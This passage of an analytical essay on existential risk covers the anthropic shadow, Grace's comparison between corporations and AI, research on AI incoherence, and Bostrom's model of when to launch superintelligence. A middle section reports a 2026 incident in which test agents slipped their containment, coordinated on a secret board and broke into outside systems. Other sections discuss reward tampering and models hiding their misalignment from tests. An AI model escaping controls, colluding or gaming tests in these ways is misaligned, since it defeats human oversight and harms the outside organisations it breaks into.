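Some evidence avoids the problem. Craters on the Moon record how often large objects pass through this part of the solar system, and impacts there would not have killed the people who now count the craters. Astronomers can also look for asteroids that have not yet hit anything. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics or for weapons that nobody has invented.

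The anthropic shadow also has little effect on estimates of the risk of nuclear war. If a nuclear war killed a tenth of humanity, the other nine-tenths could look back on it. With P at 10% and Q at 90%, the formula gives 9.1%, barely below the true risk. The record of nuclear peace is weak evidence mainly because it covers only 81 years. For a pathogen that could kill everyone, even a much longer record might not establish the risk, so estimates have to depend on what laboratories can make, who has access to it and how quickly others could respond.

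## Whether a tolerable present is evidence that AI will turn out tolerably

Past survival is weak evidence about the risk of great wars and engineered plagues. People have much more experience with powerful organizations, and Katja Grace's argument about corporations relies on that experience. If her comparison holds, humanity has coped for centuries with something like misaligned AI.

### The case against AI, applied to corporations

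Grace sets out the standard case for existential risk from AI in three steps, each with its own supporting reasons. The last column of the table shows how they apply to corporations.

| Step in the case about AI | Reasons people give for it | The same step for corporations |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI system will probably pursue goals | Such systems are profitable, training may produce them by accident, and a system with inconsistent goals has a reason to make them consistent | Companies that pursue goals are profitable too, though the point about training does not carry over |
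| Its goals will probably be disastrous for people | Safe goals are hard to find, harmful ones can be useful for a while, and nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goal they intend | A company that only maximizes revenue can also be useful for a while, and its founders cannot fix what it will pursue in fifty years |
| Systems with such goals would take control of the future | They might destroy humanity quickly, or gather money and power until people no longer have any say | A large company has far more knowledge and money than any one person |

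If this reasoning were sound, corporations would probably ruin the world. They do cause real problems, but few people consider them an existential threat. Grace concludes that the argument about AI is incomplete. Perhaps corporations don't ruin the world because they consist of humans, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. If so, anyone who fears AI has to show that AI will be different in that respect. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

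### What the argument takes for granted

The comparison is reassuring only if the status quo premise holds for a world shaped by corporations, since not having killed everyone is a low standard. WHO attributes more than seven million deaths a year to tobacco, nearly thirty times as many as organized violence caused in 2025. Companies competing to sell cheap meat are also responsible for much of the factory farming that made the total for animals so bad. An AI that did this much harm would not have caused an existential catastrophe, but hardly anyone would say it had turned out well.

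The record is also short. London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600, and humanity has survived alongside corporations for the 425 years since. By the test used earlier for nuclear weapons, that record rules out only extinction risks above about 0.7% a year, and a risk of 0.7% a year amounts to roughly an even chance of extinction per century. Selection effects may weaken the evidence further.

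How much someone should learn from the record depends on their prior beliefs. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that powerful misaligned systems always ruin the world, that they ruin it only once nobody can stop them, and that they never do. The world is full of corporations and has survived, which rules out "always". But people have so far been able to stop corporations, so the record fits the other two possibilities equally well. This person should therefore lower their estimate of the chance that an unstoppable misaligned AI would ruin the world from two in three to one in two.

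That is a large change, but hardly anyone who fears superintelligence believes "always". For someone who gives "always" 2% and splits the rest evenly, the chance drops only from 51% to 50%. It matters far more why people have been able to stop corporations, and whether the same restraints would work on AI.

### Corporations consist of people

A company acts only through people, who have interests of their own. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that even a tobacco company's staff might balk at a plan to turn everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. (Paperclips are the standard example of a pointless goal that a misaligned AI might pursue regardless of the harm.) The law can also punish individuals. Managers who had a rival's chief executive murdered would risk prison, while much of the benefit would go to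 shareholders.

An AI system has no staff who might refuse. This restraint would carry over only if AI kept needing human cooperation or had values close enough to human ones. Grace thinks its values might be close enough, because people's values differ, which leaves a range of acceptable ones to aim for, and because AI already learns some human things very accurately. For example, a program that generates pictures of faces almost never leaves out the nose.

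Critics answer that such a program has seen vast numbers of faces, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman conduct. Developers have to reward results that look good to them, and a system can learn to make bad results look good. If a security system were rewarded whenever the cameras showed no burglary, it could earn the reward by tampering with the cameras as well as by stopping burglars. An AI system's values might seem right in every ordinary test and still be badly wrong. The objection is weaker for a system that only copies people, but developers want systems that do better than people.

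### Corporations are not much smarter than people

Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, based on the speed of thought, the number of minds working together, and the quality of thought. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, corporations come closest to the second, collective kind. Boeing can design a better airliner than any single engineer could, because many people can work on different parts. But Arbital notes that in 2010 a company that had to win at the board game Go could have done little better than hire a strong player. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once won a game against everyone who joined in over the internet.

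Robert Miles's video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* illustrates the limit with a simple model. Suppose the quality of one person's ideas averages 100, with about two-thirds of them between 80 and 120. If a team always uses its best idea, that idea averages about 150 for a team of 100 people and about 165 for 1,000. (Miles gives lower figures, about 125 and 135, which fit a narrower spread than the one he states, but the pattern is the same.) Eight billion people would reach only about 228.

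Real companies do worse than this, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and someone in charge has to recognize the best one. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator thought was a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, but a committee of human experts would almost certainly have rejected it.

Companies are also slow to react. More staff can finish more work in a year, but a decision still takes at least as long as the slowest person involved needs. Miles thinks this is a big part of why governments can control companies, because governments are slow too but can sometimes keep up. Companies are also limited in size. Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million staff, or one in every 3,900 people in the world. Developers can copy an AI system as many times as their computers allow, and they have commercial reasons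 to keep building more capable ones.

Defenders of the comparison reply that a superhuman AI would be surrounded by others like it. Francisco Pizarro set out to conquer the Inca Empire with 168 men, and a modern soldier has far deadlier weapons than they had. Yet no single soldier can take over a modern country, because other soldiers are just as well armed and most would not join in. The reply depends on AI systems restraining one another rather than cooperating against people.

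### Corporations are not coherent

If corporations are too muddled to pursue any goal ruthlessly, AI might be too. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), an AI researcher, tested this idea with a small survey. Volunteers with a background in neuroscience or machine learning ranked 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models, some by intelligence and others by coherence, meaning how well an entity's behaviour fits one consistent set of goals. Within each category, the entities that ranked higher on intelligence ranked lower on coherence. Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence.

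Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements. They tested AI models from 2025 repeatedly on the same tasks and split the errors into bias, which is the same mistake every time, and variance, which is a different result each time:

Error = Bias² + Variance

The researchers defined incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. This share grew the longer a model reasoned or acted. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no better or slightly worse on hard ones. The researchers suggested that future AI failures might look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

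*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a sharp reply to *The Hot Mess of AI*, argues that incoherence in this sense has little to do with danger. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, and another has a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0009. The second model's total error is a hundredth of the first's, but its incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 90% instead of 10%. In the online discussion, the *Hot Mess* researchers agreed that they had overstated some implications for alignment and had studied only one aspect of coherence.

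Even real incoherence offers little protection. Sohl-Dickstein himself allows that an agent's effective power is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that uses 80% of it coherently has an effective power of 8, while one with a capability of 1,000 that uses only 10% has 100. Google is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees, but it is far more powerful. A reader in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* noted that the reassuring conclusion holds only if weaker agents are safe from stronger, less coherent ones. People farm and kill chickens even though, by the raters' standard, people are less coherent than simpler animals.

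### Governments can restrain corporations

The East India Company had its own army and came to rule much of India. During its rule in Bengal, a famine that began in 1769 killed at least a million people, and perhaps many more, while the company kept collecting taxes. Most modern companies have much less freedom, because governments can fine them, break them up or shut them down.

*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace, argues that the most powerful AI systems are best compared to governments, the most powerful human organizations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times. Some have seized great power and caused disasters, though none has ruled everyone. Companies might have built such arsenals too if governments had let them. Companies may therefore have a better record partly because more powerful organizations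 restrain them, and a superintelligence might have nothing more powerful to restrain it.

Some legal scholars hope to extend this kind of control to AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a new kind of corporation, the "A-corp", through which AI agents could acquire resources. Courts could monitor these corporations, confiscate their assets and dissolve any that misbehaved. But an AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to defy the courts, and an A-corp would help it gain that power. The paper replies that misaligned agents would want resources anyway and would otherwise gather them less visibly. That is a reasonable argument while courts can still overpower the agents. But governments already struggle to tax multinational companies whose accountants find gaps in the law, and a superintelligence could put far more effort into finding them.

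People avoid being overpowered by companies partly by watching which ones are trustworthy and making them compete for customers. AI Impacts also suggests that people could treat AI systems the same way. This would work best where customers can judge the results, and less well for a system that can make bad results look good.

Some people reject Grace's comparison because they think corporations already threaten the world. A commenter on *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* expected some readers who are terrified of AI to find giant corporations almost as frightening. Climate change is the usual example, though the evidence now points to a fairly low risk of extinction from it. AI itself is a better example, since companies are leading the effort to build superintelligence. If that effort ends in catastrophe, corporations will have caused it. Using their good record so far to show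 that this project is safe requires assuming that it resembles their earlier ones.

Every corporation is subject to several restraints at once: human staff, limited intelligence, slow reactions, rivals and the law. We therefore can't tell from their record which restraints are needed to keep corporations tolerable. To infer from it that AI will be tolerable, we would have to show that AI will be subject to all of these restraints, or that any missing ones don't matter.

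The way people treat animals may be a closer comparison for an AI without these restraints. AI Impacts includes the argument that AI could dominate humans as humans dominate other species, along with the objection that elephants are smarter than beetles but don't rule them. The objection shows that greater intelligence isn't always enough for one species to dominate another. But humans also had technology and wanted something from other animals, and they created factory farming.

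### What AI agents did in July 2026

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides some direct evidence about whether AI systems cooperate against their makers' wishes and whether their makers can control them. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models running as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The main cause was a highly capable, unreleased research model, and the agents were running with reduced safeguards.

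Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret board. METR counted about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which joined the attack. The same month, Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

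These events count against the hope that AI systems will restrain one another. The evidence is limited because the agents all came from one developer, OpenAI, and were working on similar tasks. Agents with different makers and goals might cooperate less readily. Still, more than half of these agents joined an attack on an outside company, though nobody had asked them to work together.

The agents also seem to have been coherent enough to be dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that they were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". This resembles a danger that Hägele and colleagues had said would remain even if their results held, which is that AI systems coherently pursue badly chosen goals that developers trained them to pursue. In 2022 Grace suggested that if AI systems were only loosely goal-directed, they might rarely do anything shocking. That description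 fits the present less well than it did then.

On the other hand, the known harm was limited to computer systems. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. An agent that is only trying to do well on a test has no obvious reason to hurt anyone. But this agent had no permission to enter another company's systems, and more harmful actions might also help a more capable agent with its task.

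The companies' control was weaker than the small amount of damage suggests. OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and the behaviour first appeared in May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI has since tightened its controls and paused some training, so the incident also shows that developers can react to a failure they notice.

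Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. Her worry is understandable, since a more capable system might hide its behaviour better. But a few incidents can't show how often such attacks happen, because nobody outside the companies knows how many similar tests ended without a break-in.

### What low ratings and limited harm can predict

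Developers' own risk reports are more reassuring. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on its own to be very low but not negligible. Such reports are useful evidence about the model they cover, because the developer can test it and inspect how people use it. Ratings of what people could do by misusing a model are separate, and some have risen sharply, especially for hacking.

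A low risk rating for one model is much weaker evidence about the next. If the rating is low because the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, it stops being informative once a more capable model exists. A rating based on the model showing no inclination to cause harm may carry over, provided that developers train the next model similarly and would notice a change. Ratings also depend on the conditions they assume. A rating for a released model with its safeguards on would not have covered the unreleased model with reduced safeguards that OpenAI was testing in July. Outside checks matter too, because developers have a commercial interest in the result.

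The limited harm so far has a similar weakness as evidence. Harm depends on how often AI systems overstep their permissions and how much damage they do each time. Suppose an agent oversteps in one task out of 10,000 and causes $1,000 of damage each time, an average of 10 cents per task. If its successor oversteps a tenth as often but does 1,000 times as much damage each time, the average rises to $10. Someone who tracked only the number of incidents would miss this increase.

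Incidents are better evidence of how AI systems are inclined to behave than of how much damage they will do, but better training can remove an inclination. To predict whether it will, researchers need to know what caused the inclination. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. They therefore could not trace the behaviour back to its origins in May.

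According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller investigation would require outside researchers to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. If it did, developers would have reason to expect the same change to help with the next model. Without such tests, developers can only wait to see whether the behaviour recurs.

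## Weighing the present against superintelligence for people alive now

Nobody yet knows how likely superintelligence is to end in disaster, but Bostrom tries to calculate how high the risk would have to be before people alive today were better off without it. The answer depends partly on how long and how good their lives are now. He takes the person-affecting view and leaves out what he calls arcane questions, such as whether the world is a simulation.

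### The patient and the operation

Critics of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks this is misleading because people will also die without superintelligence. He compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, the patient will have many years of better health.

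Whether and when to operate on a patient depends on how risky the operation is, whether a better surgeon will soon be available, how much better the patient's life would be afterwards, and how the patient feels about risk. Bostrom finds that the decision about superintelligence involves similar factors, and he adds them to his model one by one.

The comparison with a heart patient makes the present look worse than it is, because the patient has a few months left while the average living person has about forty years. Someone with forty good years ahead would want much better odds, or a much larger benefit, before agreeing to surgery. The case for the gamble therefore depends heavily on how much life superintelligence would add.

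### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence today or never does. The calculation uses quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good they are, and the mortality hazard, which is the chance that a living person dies within a year. If the hazard stays constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by the hazard. The symbols are:

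- *x*, the risk that the launch kills everyone at once
- *m*₀, the mortality hazard without superintelligence
- *m*₁, the mortality hazard after a successful launch
- *q*₀, the quality of a year of life without superintelligence
- *q*₁, the quality of a year of life after a successful launch

Without a launch, a person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ QALYs. With one, the expectation is (1 − *x*) · *q*₁/*m*₁. The launch raises the expectation if

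*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

Bostrom sets average remaining life without superintelligence at 40 years, roughly the difference between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). That makes *m*₀ 2.5% a year. For *m*₁ he assumes rejuvenation treatments would give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

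| Remaining life without superintelligence | Remaining life after a successful launch | Quality of life afterwards | A launch raises expected QALYs if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years | 1,400 years | The same | 97% |
| 40 years | 1,400 years | Twice as good | 98.6% |
| 40 years | 60 years | The same | 33% |
| 40 years | 60 years | Twice as good | 67% |
| 40 years | 40 years | Twice as good | 50% |

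The quality of people's present lives hardly affects the result if they would gain more than a thousand years, but it matters a great deal if they would gain twenty years or none.

Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A reader in the online discussion of the paper imagined a deal that kills 97% of people for certain and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Under the rule, this is exactly as good as a 97% risk of killing everyone, yet most people would call it monstrous. Bostrom replied that the rule shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance. This is a fair defence, but it also means a gain in average life expectancy isn't a sufficient reason to launch.

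The rule works only if *q*₀ is positive, as Bostrom stipulates. If present life were below the neutral point, *q*₀ would be negative and the limit would exceed 100%, so even certain death would count as an improvement. If the neutral point were 5 on Gallup's ladder, this would be true for the average person in India. Few Indians would agree, which is another reason to doubt that 5 is right. Anyone who uses the rule to argue that the present is bad enough to justify risking it has already assumed that it is better than non-existence.

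### How long to wait for a lower risk

Humanity could also launch superintelligence later, after more safety work. Bostrom assumes this work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Early on, a year of waiting lowers the risk by several percentage points, while 2.5% of people die in the meantime, so waiting is worthwhile. The reductions shrink as the risk does. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19% and the benefit of reducing it for another year would about equal the loss from deaths during that year.

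The formula for the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) · ln[*p*₀ · (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate (0.105 for 10% a year). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of Bostrom's results:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% | Initial risk 99% |
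|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon finishes the work, while slow progress means people die waiting for very little added safety. The longest delays are justified when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

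In this model, people who repeated the calculation every year would eventually stop waiting, because the risk at which they should stop stays the same while the actual risk falls towards it. But Bostrom sees a danger of endless delay if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

A constant hazard of 2.5% gives the right average remaining life but puts far too many deaths in the near future. In a world of 8.2 billion people, it implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than the model implies. The actual hazard will rise as the people now alive grow older, perhaps to about 1% a year in fifteen years. With a hazard of 1% in the formula, the best delay for an initial risk of 50% and yearly progress of 10% is about 17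 years instead of 9.4. The now-or-never rule doesn't have this problem, because it uses only average remaining life.

For people alive now, ordinary death is a much stronger reason to hurry than background risks such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. Adding 0.1% a year for those risks, close to Ord's estimate, to the 2.5% hazard shortens the best delay by only about four months.

### Caring less about distant years

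So far the model gives a year of life in the distant future the same value as next year. Some people care less about distant years even if they are sure to be alive then, and a discount rate represents this preference. At a rate of 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now.

Discounting greatly reduces the value of a very long life. With Bostrom's death rates and a 3% annual discount rate, an average of 1,400 more years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an average of 40 is worth about 18. The long life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as valuable. If quality of life stays the same, the now-or-never limit falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% limit therefore depends on people valuing years of life centuries from now as much as the years just ahead.

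Discounting also lengthens the best delay. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. With progress of 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The shorter delays apply to people who reject discounting, perhaps because their later years will matter just as much to them when those years arrive.

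### What the quality of present life contributes

The table varies only how good life after superintelligence would be compared with life now. It keeps the initial risk at 50%, yearly safety progress at 10% and the discount rate at 3%. The first three delays are Bostrom's, and the other figures follow from his formulas.

| Life after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never to launch | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best delay |
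|---|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 44% | 15% | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 72% | 25% | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 94% | 32% | 4.1 years |
| Infinitely better | 100% | 34% | 3.6 years |

Doubling the quality of later life shortens the best delay by 4.6 years. Making later life ten times as good instead of twice as good shortens the delay by only another 2.6 years, and no further improvement could shorten it by more than about half a year. A worse present has the same effect as a better future, because only the ratio of their quality matters.

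The effect levels off because the risk at which to stop waiting is the product of two numbers. One is the now-or-never limit, which rises with quality but can't exceed 100%. The other is

(*m*₀ + *ρ*) / (*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

where *ρ* is the discount rate. This compares the yearly loss from death and impatience with the rate of safety progress. With these settings it is 0.055/0.160, or 34%. Quality doesn't appear in it. Once the future is so attractive that the years before launch hardly matter, people should simply maximize their chance of reaching it. Launching too early might kill everyone, and waiting too long means more people die of other causes first, however wonderful the future would be.

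Without discounting, the best delay depends almost entirely on mortality. It is 9.4 years if life after superintelligence is as good as life now and 9.1 years if it is infinitely better. A person who expects to gain over a thousand years already has a very strong reason to reach them, and making those years better adds little to it.

Whether a higher discount rate lengthens or shortens the best delay can depend on how good life is after the launch. If life is no better than now, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life is twice as good, the same change shortens the delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

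The dispute about the neutral point has a limited effect on these results. Suppose superintelligence would put everyone on the top step of Gallup's ladder, while the average person is now at 5.65. If the neutral point is 2, life after superintelligence would be 2.2 times as good as life now, and the best delay is 6.4 years. If it is 5, life would be 7.7 times as good, and the best delay is 4.3 years. People who disagree about whether the average life today is good or barely tolerable should therefore differ by about two years on when to launch. Progress before launch has a similar effect. If present life became 50% better while life after superintelligence stayed the same, the best delay would rise from 6.7 years to 8.7.

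### Dislike of risk

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. Bostrom represents this by raising total QALYs to a power below 1, which makes each additional QALY worth less than the one before. Health economists' estimates of that power range from 0.65 to 0.85, and he uses 0.74. Doubling a person's remaining QALYs then makes them only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is worth less than the years the person already has.

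If later life is twice as good and the other settings stay the same, the best delay rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Even then, the best launch date for this moderately cautious person carries a 20.6% chance that everyone dies. Estimates based on ordinary lifespans probably can't show how people feel about a gamble like that.

### A pause before deployment

Safety progress may also speed up once researchers can examine the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore divides the future into phases. In Phase 1, nobody can yet build the system, and researchers work with weaker ones. Phase 2 begins when developers could launch it but choose to wait. Safety progress is very fast at first, because researchers can test the actual system and use its abilities in their work. Progress slows as they run out of problems they know how to solve.

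In one of his eight scenarios, Phase 1 lasts five years and reduces the risk by 10% a year. In Phase 2, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. If the initial risk is 50%, it falls to about 30% by the end of Phase 1, to 21% after the next 0.3 years, and to 15% a year later. The best choice is to launch then, after a pause of 1.3 years. The best pause is 0.3 years if the initial risk is 20%, and 4.9 years if it is 99%.

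The same pause lengths recur throughout the results because they match the points at which Bostrom assumed safety progress would slow. The fast stages end after 3.6 months and 1.3 years, and the next stage ends after 6.3 years. In 32 of the 44 cases where any pause is worthwhile, the best pause is exactly one of these lengths. The model supports the general conclusion that waiting is worthwhile while safety is improving rapidly, but it is not evidence that the rapid improvement will last about a year.

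If decision-makers could also shorten Phase 1, Bostrom finds that they often should, to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice is sound only if that period will come no matter how hastily people build the system, and if someone can pause when it does.

In another version, nobody knows the initial risk, which is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Developers test the system each time its risk has fallen by another fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. A system with a 95% risk therefore nearly always fails. But a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass hardly distinguishes between them.

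In the scenario with five years of Phase 1, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by about two years, because good results make an earlier launch worthwhile. Decision-makers do better to launch when the evidence is good enough than to fix a date in advance, provided that the test results are reliable. Häggström points to growing evidence that present AI systems are beginning to understand their own situation, which might lead a misaligned superintelligence to hide its misalignment. If dangerous systems passed tests because they recognized them as tests, good results could be worse than no tests at all.

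### Who gains from an early launch

The launch date that is best for humanity as a whole isn't best for every person. With the same starting risk, safety progress and discount rate as before, and life after launch twice as good, the formula's best delay is about three months for someone who can expect to live ten more years and 8.4 years for someone who can expect sixty. The best delay is shorter for older people because they are less likely to survive a long one and would lose fewer years if the launch failed.

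People with bad lives also have less to lose. The best delay is 6.7 years for someone whose life superintelligence would make twice as good and 4.1 years for someone whose life it would make ten times as good. Having more years left is a reason to be more patient. Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left on average, even though poor countries have younger populations, so poverty and a short remaining life tend to go together.

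On the prioritarian view, which gives the worse off more weight, the launch should therefore come sooner than in the main calculations. This holds if the worse off are people with few years left, since the old then get more weight. If they are instead people who have had few years so far, the view favours the young, who can wait.

Bostrom rejects the latter standard with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill both at 30, and there is only one dose of a medicine that would let its recipient live to 50. It seems wrong to give the 10-year-old priority merely for having lived less so far, since both will die at the same age without the medicine. He finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. In rich countries, he expects people around 80 to have the shortest lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress and people of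 100 have already lived longer than most. That again gives the old more weight and favours an earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

What he calls the "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70, but further years add little, much as a full cup can't hold more water. A 30-year-old then has forty valuable years ahead with or without superintelligence, which can only improve their quality. If it doubles their quality, launching immediately is better than never launching only if the risk is below 50%, instead of 98.6%. A 75-year-old has almost nothing to lose, but a prioritarian would give more weight to the young, who haven't yet had a full life. The best launch date on this view is considerably later.

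Bostrom thinks the full cup view is tempting because old age now brings pain, loneliness and decline, which rejuvenation would remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people well past 70 still value life, but much weaker evidence that they would value a sixth or tenth century. Someone could therefore put the limit at 150 years and still reject the value of most of the 1,400 years.

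### Children, and a world that continues

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, shares Häggström's objection that counting QALYs omits much of what living people want. In the online discussion, he said that people want, for example, their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that they may want to live in a world they understand.

On children, Bostrom replied that the paper does consider concern for relatives. A grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but the grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel. He suggested that AI could help people understand the world, much of which already baffles them. He agreed that people want the world to survive, but left this for a separate analysis of existential risk.

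Häggström objects that affection cancels out in this way only among the living, because someone who cares about future generations gets nothing back from them that would favour an earlier launch. The objection is correct, so leaving out concern for future generations makes the best launch dates too early for anyone who cares about them.

Another participant in the discussion calculated how much difference such concerns could make. With an initial risk of 20%, safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting, the best delay for purely selfish people is 8 months, and they can expect 1,120 more years of life. If they would give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they could wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. If they would give up half, they could wait at least 28 years in every case the participant examined. Small departures from selfishness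 can therefore change the best date more than any plausible change in the estimate of how good life is now.

Another critic wrote that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality. By the now-or-never rule, people in the Middle Ages should have accepted a 96% chance of extinction in return for a 4% chance of living another 1,400 years. If they had lost, nobody alive today would exist. Bostrom replied to critics of his approach that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. But an approach with this result can't be the only basis for a decision on behalf of humanity.

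### Nobody has signed the consent form

A surgeon asks the patient for permission, but superintelligence would be a single operation on more than eight billion patients, and under the model, they would choose different dates for it. Häggström criticizes Bostrom for saying nothing about consent and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He anticipates the reply that people are confused about what they want and would agree with the calculation if they thought clearly. He regards this as paternalism, and objects to it when pursuing a longer life means accepting a 95% chance that everyone dies.

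Bostrom wrote in the discussion that a patient makes the final decision but can still benefit from an analysis of the options. Similarly, he argued, one can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it. He expects that processes that are neither ideal nor fully legitimate will determine the outcome anyway, so he is more interested in how various people might influence it. This justifies doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a developer or government may act on the result without asking anyone.

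Häggström's 95% figure is an extreme case among Bostrom's results rather than a typical recommendation. It comes only from calculations with no discounting and no safety progress. If safety work removes even 0.1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice at an initial risk of 95% is to wait 16.9 years before launching. With a 3% discount rate, no safety progress and no improvement in quality, the best choice at an initial risk of 50% is never to launch.

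Both critics also fear that people will use the paper to support more than it establishes. Häggström worries that Bostrom can answer any objection to the apparent message of his calculations, which is to hurry, by pointing to their limited scope. He is especially worried about how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, might read the paper. Bostrom conceded that people may well quote it to support more than it shows. His wording makes this easier, since his conclusion calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that this holds only from the perspective he has chosen.

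### How large the gain would be

Some readers thought the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, and said he had chosen it to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk was high. He added that even with lifespans of a billion years, his later models would not favour an immediate launch for every realistic combination of assumptions. With 3% discounting and life twice as good, replacing 1,400 years with a billion shortens the best delay by only about a month. Reducing the gain also makes little difference at first. If a background risk of 0.1% a year continued after the launch, people would live for about another 580 years instead of 1,400, and the now-or-never limit would fall only from 97% to 93%.

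Unequal access is a more serious problem. One participant in the discussion suggested that only about 3,000 billionaires might get the long lives, which would raise the world's average remaining life by less than five hours. If 1% of people had 1,400 years left and everyone else had 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the now-or-never limit would be 25%. The other 99% would take the risk without benefiting. Bostrom accepts that people in the leading country or company might gain more than others, but sets this question aside in the paper.

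The model also assumes that a failed launch means a quick death. Another commenter thought it more likely that a small group would control superintelligence and hold everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as the successful one would be good, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 49%, before any discounting. But a misaligned superintelligence might instead leave many people alive, so Bostrom thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. Which correction is larger depends on what the survivors' lives would be like.

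### Longer lives without superintelligence

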